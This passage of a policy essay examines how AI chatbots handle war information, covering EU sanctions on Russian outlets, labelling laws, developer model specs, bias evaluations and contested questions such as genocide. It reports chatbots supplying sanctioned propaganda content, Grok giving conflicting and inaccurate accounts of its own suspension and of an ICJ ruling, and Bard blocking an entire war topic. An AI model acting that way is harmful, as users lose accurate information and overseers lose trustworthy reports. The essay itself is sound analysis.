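That restraint protects free expression but makes the provision slow, and a fake evacuation warning does its damage within an hour. A war outside Europe also might not meet the test, even if fakes from it fill European feeds. The provision would therefore suit a long campaign against an EU country better than the start of an air war.

### Sanctions on Russian outlets

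The EU banned RT and Sputnik within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and has since banned many other outlets. As proposed, the ban covered both broadcasting and "facilitating or otherwise contributing to" the spread of their content, according to Reuters' *EU commission proposes sanction on RT, Sputnik access to Europe* (2022). In May 2024 the Commission clarified that platforms may not host these outlets' channels or make them available to people in the EU, as Science Feedback's *European Union* (2024) explains.

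Enforcement is weak even for ordinary websites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested 58 domains belonging to 26 sanctioned outlets on the largest internet providers in six EU countries. Ukrainska Pravda's *Sanctioned Russian media still accessible in EU* (2025) reports that the providers failed to block access in 76% of tests. The Commission has not kept a definitive list of the domains, so an outlet can easily move to a new address.

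Chatbots can also bypass the ban, as the tests by Reporters Without Borders showed. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok readily supplied sanctioned content and didn't consistently mention the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's chatbot, now called Vibe, supplied it only after repeated requests. Meta AI refused, which shows that compliance is technically possible.

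Chatbots don't yet seem to be a major route to Kremlin-linked websites. Insight News Media estimated that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight of these sites in the last quarter of 2025, a fraction of the sites' traffic, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso. But people who read a chatbot's summary often don't click through to the source, so visit counts understate how many people receive the content.

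It is unclear how far the ban applies to a chatbot's answers, and no court seems to have ruled on the question. A chatbot that reproduces a page of RT's headlines for someone in Paris does much the same as a website that reposts them. It is harder to object when a chatbot names a sanctioned outlet as its source and puts the claim in context, as newspapers do every day. GDI argues that citing an outlet this way need not be a problem.

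Reporters Without Borders wants the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is meeting its duty to limit systemic disinformation risks, and to start proceedings against the other companies. A ruling could depend on whether the user asked for the outlet or the chatbot picked it.

### Labelling laws elsewhere, and the danger to real evidence

China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content since September 2025, and its platforms must check for the metadata and flag content they suspect is AI-generated. India's labelling rules, introduced in February 2026, require platforms to have users declare AI-generated content, check those declarations and label the content. The rules also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove content after an official order.

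A three-hour deadline might stop a dangerous fake from spreading, but it leaves a platform little time to check whether an order targets a fake or something true but embarrassing. During the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, before these rules existed, X said India had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts, including those of international news organisations. X added that in most cases the government had not specified which posts broke the law.

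Governments at war have a reason to misuse powers to label or remove content, since real footage of a bombed school can harm them more than a fake would. Labelling is less drastic than removal, but a false "AI-generated" label on real footage would make a government's claim that the footage is fake look like a technical finding.

Platforms can also destroy evidence without government involvement. In 2017, YouTube's new software for finding extremist videos removed large numbers of clips that Syrians had posted to document their civil war. In 2020, Human Rights Watch found that about 11% of the online material it had cited in its reports as evidence of abuses had disappeared. Software for detecting AI fakes could also lead platforms to remove real evidence, because it is especially unreliable on war footage.

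The AI Act's marking rule may cause a milder version of the problem. It exempts standard editing, such as removing dust spots or rescaling a clip, but not substantive changes. If a witness in Gaza uses AI to sharpen a dark video or to replace a bystander's face for their protection, the tool may have to mark the result as AI-manipulated. The mark would be accurate, but people who wanted to dismiss the video would cite it.

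Some safeguards are fairly simple. Platforms can use labels that specify what AI changed, give the person who posted the footage a quick way to appeal, and keep a non-public copy of war footage they remove so that investigators can still request it years later.

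## How a model should behave when asked about a war

The companies that build chatbots decide how their models should answer when someone asks who bombed a school, and most publish at least some of the instructions they give those models. Labelling laws and payment rules have little bearing on these answers because they deal with pictures and posts that already exist.

### What developers tell their models

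The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's instructions for its models, separates factual questions from moral ones (OpenAI, 2025). On factual questions, the model should use reliable sources and emphasise the best-supported position. On moral questions, it should describe the main views without taking a side, but it should state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view, and regards refusing to discuss a polarising subject as "itself a form of agenda".

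These rules don't settle some of the hardest questions about a war. A model that follows them will say that genocide is wrong, but people usually want to know whether a particular campaign is genocide. When a subject has several sides, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". In a war, the level of acceptance often doesn't match the evidence. Hundreds of millions of people may accept their government's denial of an air strike even though missile fragments and satellite images contradict it.

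OpenAI also ranks its rules by how easily others can override them. Objectivity is a default that developers and users can change, so a company could build an app on OpenAI's model that argues for one belligerent, and the app's users might not know. The rules are stricter for ChatGPT itself, where adapting the model to a country or language must not override objectivity unless local law requires it. Someone who asks in Hebrew about an air strike should get the same facts as someone who asks in Arabic. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Chupilkin found that models from three companies, including OpenAI, rate statements about Ukraine differently depending on the language.

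According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could reduce one-sided rejections of premises in questions about war.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets similar defaults. Claude should be accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive subjects, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. It should try to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". It should also never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, since such an answer may deprive someone of useful information. Businesses that build on Claude can switch off the balanced presentation, for example for debate practice. Anthropic's short list of absolute prohibitions includes biological weapons and child sexual abuse material, but not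 pictures of violence or war propaganda, so Claude has to weigh the likely harm of each request for those against its benefits.

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the "white genocide" incident. An early published prompt told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". One from July 2025 told it to look for sources representing all parties but to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Some scepticism about newspapers is reasonable in wartime. But it could make Grok rely more on posts on X, many of which come from the belligerents and their supporters.

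When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Google's guidelines for the Gemini app favour balance on political subjects and bar sensational or gratuitous violence, real or fictional. OpenAI also bars extreme gore but makes exceptions for contexts such as news and history, which might allow a picture of a war crime.

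### Tests of even-handedness

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair contained the same kind of request, written from opposing positions, such as Democratic and Republican views of healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

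Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the first four as roughly equal. The comparison probably favours Claude somewhat, because Claude ran with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Using Claude as the judge seems to have mattered less, since GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise.

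The judge also recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus did so most often, in 46% of its answers. Acknowledging the other side is usually a sign of fairness in a persuasive essay about taxes, but in an answer about who shelled a monastery, it may mean repeating a denial that nobody has any reason to believe.

OpenAI's test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to heavily slanted. A model scored the answers on whether the chatbot expressed political opinions, dismissed or inflamed the user's views, covered the sides unevenly, or refused without good reason. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a critical article from the time, points out that OpenAI never defined "bias". Still, the slanted wording makes the test more relevant to wars, because questions about wars often contain an accusation.

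Neither company built its test around wars. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't assess international politics and that it judged only single replies, whereas real users argue back. Both tests also measure fairness rather than accuracy. Suppose a tester separately requests an essay arguing that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and one arguing that Ukraine invaded Russia. Two equally detailed essays would look even-handed, but the second would be false. This is a smaller problem for disputes over healthcare policy, where each side has a reasonable case.

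Abboud and colleagues criticise both tests for often missing subtler differences in wording, argument and legal standards, which their own English-only test is designed to catch. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broader set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's whole rulebook. A test designed for wars would ask the same questions in both sides' languages and check each answer against what investigators knew at the time.

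### Declining to answer

A serious argument for having a chatbot decline questions in the first hours after an attack is that it might otherwise name the wrong culprit, and a popular chatbot could repeat that error to a great many people. In late 2023, soon after the Gaza war began, Google switched off answers about Israel and Gaza in its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini. Google described this as a temporary precaution because the chatbot could make mistakes about escalating conflicts.

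Blocking a whole subject also blocks well-known facts, such as the date of Hamas's attack or the terms of a truce. People who get no answer may ask a less careful chatbot or believe the first post they see. A block can also look partisan. If a chatbot discusses Ukraine freely but won't discuss Gaza, users may reasonably suspect that the company is protecting someone. OpenAI's objection to refusals is strongest here, because refusing to discuss an air strike usually helps whoever carried it out.

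Much of this harm comes from refusing a whole question when only one part of it has no answer yet. If nobody has established who fired a missile, a chatbot can tell the user that instead of replying "I can't discuss that". It can also report when the missile landed, who has blamed whom, and which organisations are investigating. Leading models differ enormously in how often they guess, so developers have room to improve.

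### Presenting each side

Many questions about a war have no factual answer, such as whether Ukraine should give up territory to end the fighting. An AI company has no special authority to settle them, and users who know the best arguments can decide for themselves. Users also need to know the warring parties' positions to follow peace talks.

Mediators often avoid assigning blame because they need both parties to keep talking. *Conflict-sensitive large language models* (2026), an unpublished conference paper, is about preparing models for mediation in armed conflicts. A model that assists a mediator may have good reason not to say who broke a ceasefire. But that reason doesn't apply when a student asks ChatGPT who broke it, because the student isn't negotiating with anyone.

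Presenting each side of a factual question leads to false balance. A government can easily deny an attack in one sentence, and a chatbot that always gives both sides equal room will then devote half its answer to the denial. The families of the dead may have no spokesperson and so get no room at all, and both governments can be wrong.

Wikipedia's more careful rule requires editors to represent the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources. A fringe view therefore gets little or no space, however many people hold it. Editors still have to decide which sources count, as their dispute over Gaza shows. In July 2024 they renamed an article about allegations of genocide to "Gaza genocide", and its text later stated the genocide as a fact. In November 2025 Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, objected that this violated neutrality. He suggested an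 opening that would attribute the accusation and mention that others reject it. Defenders of the article replied that scholars and human rights investigators deserve more weight than governments. Both sides appealed to the same rule, and much of their disagreement was over whether a government's position on a legal question is a significant view or merely the statement of an interested party.

### Stating what the evidence supports

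When a user asks who bombed a school and investigators have a good answer, a chatbot should give that answer and the reasons for it. A list of competing claims would hide what the user wanted to know. It wouldn't be neutral either, because the chatbot would still choose which claims to include and which to put first. If the chatbot gives a conclusion and its reasons, the user can at least see what to dispute.

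One objection is that a chatbot relies on other people's reports, which may all depend on one mistaken source. Another is that if a newspaper gets something wrong, its competitors may get it right, whereas a single model's mistake can reach people in a hundred countries who don't know they all asked the same program. Fluent prose can also make a weak conclusion sound like an expert finding.

X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025. When the account returned, Grok gave several conflicting explanations. One was that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, a claim Grok said the International Court of Justice, UN experts, Amnesty International and the Israeli group B'Tselem had substantiated. Elon Musk called the suspension "a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know the reason for it. Musk has an interest in describing it that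 way, but Grok's explanation is hardly evidence, because a chatbot has no inside information about a decision on its own account.

The more useful lesson is that a chatbot has to report correctly what each source decided if it is to state what the evidence supports. Grok misreported the Court's position. Amnesty and B'Tselem had concluded that Israel was committing genocide, but the Court had only ordered Israel to take provisional measures, which judges can do long before they decide whether a state broke the law.

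### Attributing every contested claim

News agencies handle much of this uncertainty by naming and describing the source. The Associated Press attributes its death tolls for Gaza to the territory's health ministry. Its stories commonly add that the ministry is part of the Hamas-run government, that it doesn't distinguish civilians from combatants, and that independent experts consider its records generally reliable. From these details, readers learn what the count includes and how far to trust it, which they couldn't learn from "according to the health ministry" alone.

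The BBC attributes even single words to their sources. It doesn't call Hamas "terrorists" in its own voice, but reports that the British government and others classify it as a terrorist organisation. Its editors prefer exact descriptions such as "gunmen" or "bomber", and think audiences can make their own moral judgements from the facts. After the attack of 7 October 2023, British politicians argued that this was evasive because Hamas had massacred civilians. The BBC's reasoning is persuasive if its reporters describe the massacre plainly and treat every other armed group the same way. A chatbot could follow the same practice, and give the legal classification whenever someone asks for it.

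Reporting a claim can mislead readers even when its source is named correctly. On 17 October 2023, an explosion killed many people at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. Leading news organisations published headlines reporting Palestinian officials' claim that an Israeli air strike had killed hundreds. American intelligence agencies and Human Rights Watch later judged that a misfired Palestinian rocket was the more likely cause. *The New York Times* admitted that its early coverage had relied too heavily on Hamas's claims. The headlines had named their source, but many readers probably remembered the accusation and forgot who made it.

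Attributing claims to their sources favours whoever speaks first, and with a chatbot it can also favour whoever publishes most. If a search finds a defence ministry's announcement on 20 websites, a chatbot that begins its answer with "many sources report" has counted one claim 20 times. The chatbot should trace the copies back to the ministry and cite it once. It should also mention whether the ministry has an interest in the claim and how the ministry could know whether it is true.

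Too much attribution can also make settled facts look doubtful. "According to Ukraine, Russia invaded in February 2022" is accurate, but it implies that the invasion is open to reasonable dispute. Verb choice can introduce bias too. A model that writes that one army "confirmed" a strike while the other "claimed" one favors the first army's account without adding any evidence.

### Four requests

These approaches suit different parts of an answer, so a chatbot will often need several of them at once. Attribution works well for a death toll on the first day of a war. A few hours after the strike on the school in Minab, a good answer might have been:

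> Iranian state television has reported 40 deaths as of this afternoon, 28 February. No independent count is available yet. People are still searching the site, so the number may well rise. A list of names or hospital records would make the count more reliable.

The date matters because people may see the answer later in a screenshot. An Iranian official gave a much higher figure the next day, and anyone who saw the first answer then would need to know how old it was. The answer also avoids "at least 40", which would suggest that someone had confirmed 40 deaths. If the two sides had given different tolls, the chatbot should have reported both instead of averaging them, because the midpoint between a careful count and an invented number is meaningless.

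A model should describe sources consistently. If it mentions that Hamas runs the ministry that counts deaths in Gaza, it should also mention that the Israeli army's estimate of militants killed comes from a party to the war.

For the question of who struck the school, the right answer changed within two weeks. On the first day, a chatbot could only have reported who blamed whom and that nobody had established responsibility. On 12 March, it could have answered:

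> The United States was probably responsible. *The New York Times* reported on 11 March that a US military investigation had reached that preliminary conclusion. President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March. The final report, or an independent examination of missile fragments, could change this assessment.

This answer mentions the president's claim but gives more weight to the military investigators' finding, because that finding went against their own country's interest, whereas governments routinely accuse their enemies. The same rule would apply to an Iranian investigation that blamed Iran.

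When asked about a missile strike on a school, a chatbot should treat three questions separately: who fired the missile, whether they meant to hit a school, and whether the attack was a war crime. Strong evidence on the first doesn't settle the other two. An attack based on outdated targeting data may have been a mistake, and whether it was also unlawful depends partly on what the attackers did to check the target.

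It is harder to say whether a campaign is genocide, because people disagree about the law as well as the facts. The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing, committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, as such. So proving that many members of the group died is not enough. The International Court of Justice infers intent from a pattern of conduct only when no other inference is reasonable. Amnesty and others consider this test too narrow when a state may have both a military aim and a genocidal one.

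A good answer about Gaza would give this definition and then report who has concluded what. A UN commission of inquiry found in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide. Amnesty and B'Tselem had already reached similar conclusions, as had the International Association of Genocide Scholars in a resolution that August. The resolution passed with 86% of the vote, though only about a quarter of the association's members took part. Israel rejects the accusation, arguing that it is fighting Hamas and that measures such as evacuation warnings show it does not intend to destroy Palestinians. Its critics cite statements by Israeli leaders, restrictions on food and the scale of the destruction.

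A chatbot asked whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza should say who holds each view, not just that people disagree, and it doesn't need to give a verdict of its own. It can tell the user that several major human rights investigations have found genocide and that Israel and the United States reject the finding. It should also say whether the International Court of Justice has ruled in the case South Africa brought in December 2023, because a judgment could change the answer.

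The answer about Srebrenica should be much shorter. Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys there in 1995, and international courts ruled that this was genocide. A chatbot that calls Srebrenica genocide but describes Gaza as disputed before the courts is consistent as long as it can explain that courts have reached a final ruling only on Srebrenica. It would be inconsistent if it required a final judgment to accuse an American ally of genocide but not to accuse an American enemy. Developers can check this by asking identically worded questions about Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and Hamas's attack of 7 October.

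When asked for a realistic picture of an atrocity, a model can follow Anthropic's suggestion to imagine that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and choose the best response to all of them. As with the bombed apartment block in Kharkiv, a drawing would serve most of them but not the few who want fake evidence.

Realistic AI-generated pictures can cause trouble even when people make them for good reasons. In 2023 Amnesty used such pictures of protests to illustrate its work on police violence in Colombia, saying it wanted to protect real protesters. The pictures carried an AI label, but photographers and others argued that they would damage trust in genuine evidence of abuses, and Amnesty withdrew them.

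For a real event, a generator should offer a drawing rather than a realistic picture and explain why. A chatbot with web access can also point to authenticated photographs. For a fictional massacre in a film, a realistic picture may be fine if it carries a visible label and provenance data and includes no real insignia, broadcaster's logo or recognisable person. Refusing to depict any atrocity would prevent some deception, but it would also stop survivors from illustrating what happened to them when no camera was there.

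A model should give a time and a source with a death toll. The picture, unlike the other three answers, needs a caption stating that it is not a record of the event and, preferably, whose testimony it depicts.

### Aggressors and victims

Abboud and colleagues define even-handedness as applying comparable standards of accuracy, charitable interpretation, helpfulness and scrutiny. A model can apply the same standards to an aggressor and its victim and reach different verdicts on them. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's aggression against Ukraine. A chatbot that judges both countries by whose army crossed the border will call Russia the aggressor without being biased against it.

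International law makes a similar distinction. The rules on whether a state may go to war are separate from the rules on how its forces must fight, which bind both sides equally, whoever started the war. Ukraine may defend itself, but its soldiers may not torture prisoners. Likewise, an answer about a Ukrainian strike on civilians shouldn't be gentler because Russia invaded. Nor should a chatbot reject a report of such a strike merely because Russia is usually the attacker. That history is a reason to think at first that Russia is more likely to be responsible, but evidence about the particular strike should matter more as it arrives.

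Moral philosophers disagree about whether soldiers on both sides of a war have the same right to kill one another. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that they do, even if one side is fighting an unjust war. Jeff McMahan replied in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause usually have no such right. A chatbot can present both positions when someone asks about the morality of killing Russian conscripts. It has less reason to be neutral about the law, which treats Russian conscripts and Ukrainian soldiers alike as combatants.

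Being equally helpful to both sides of a war can conflict with avoiding propaganda. A law student may need the best legal case for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a model that writes Ukraine's case should write Russia's too, noting the facts that contradict it. But Anthropic also trains Claude not to produce propaganda, and a well-written case for an invasion can easily become propaganda once someone posts it. Whether a request involves deception is a better test for refusal than which country it supports. A model can write an openly one-sided essay for either government, but it should refuse to write 50 posts from invented eyewitnesses for either one.

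If the victim of a war is telling the truth, it gains from accurate answers and has less need of invented witnesses. Holding both sides to the same standards may still seem unfair, because the victim needs more help. But a model that relaxed its standards for victims would have to decide who the victim was in every war, often before anyone knew, and with both governments claiming to be the victim.

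### Who should decide

Developers currently write these norms, and they can change them overnight by editing a system prompt. They know their products best, and users who dislike one chatbot's answers can try another. But developers also have their own interests. In mid-2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, so their chatbots could have to answer questions about a customer's air strikes. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a pledge not to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Outsiders can't easily check whether either company keeps its word.

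Companies could ask the public instead. Anthropic (2023) describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped to write principles for a model by proposing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes on them. One of the resulting principles favours the response that "most acknowledges more than one correct answer". That principle suits a question about what a just peace would look like, but not a question about which army fired the missile that hit a given school, which has only one correct answer. The participants were also all American, so people in Gaza, Kharkiv or Minab would have had no vote on how a chatbot describes the attacks on them.

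Human rights law has the advantage that most belligerents have already accepted much of it. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* recommends that Anthropic base its undefined ethical terms on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN's principles for businesses. Nossel's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* also calls for rights, along with outside supervision. Nossel sits on Meta's Oversight Board, and so has experience of such supervision but also some stake in recommending it.

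Law can supply definitions, such as that of genocide, and a reason to treat civilians on both sides alike, but it can't establish who fired a missile or how much to trust a ministry's death toll. Governments shouldn't decide those questions for chatbots, because a government at war would be judging its own conduct.

Without waiting for a law, developers could publish their system prompts and every change to them, as xAI partly does. They could also keep a public list of their chatbots' serious errors about wars, with the date each was corrected, and pay reviewers from both sides of a conflict to test the chatbot in their own languages before and during a war. Some reviewers would lobby for their own side, so they shouldn't have the final word on the answers. But a Kurdish reviewer who asked about an air strike in both Kurdish and Turkish would have noticed quickly that GPT-3.5 denied the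 strike in only one of the two languages.
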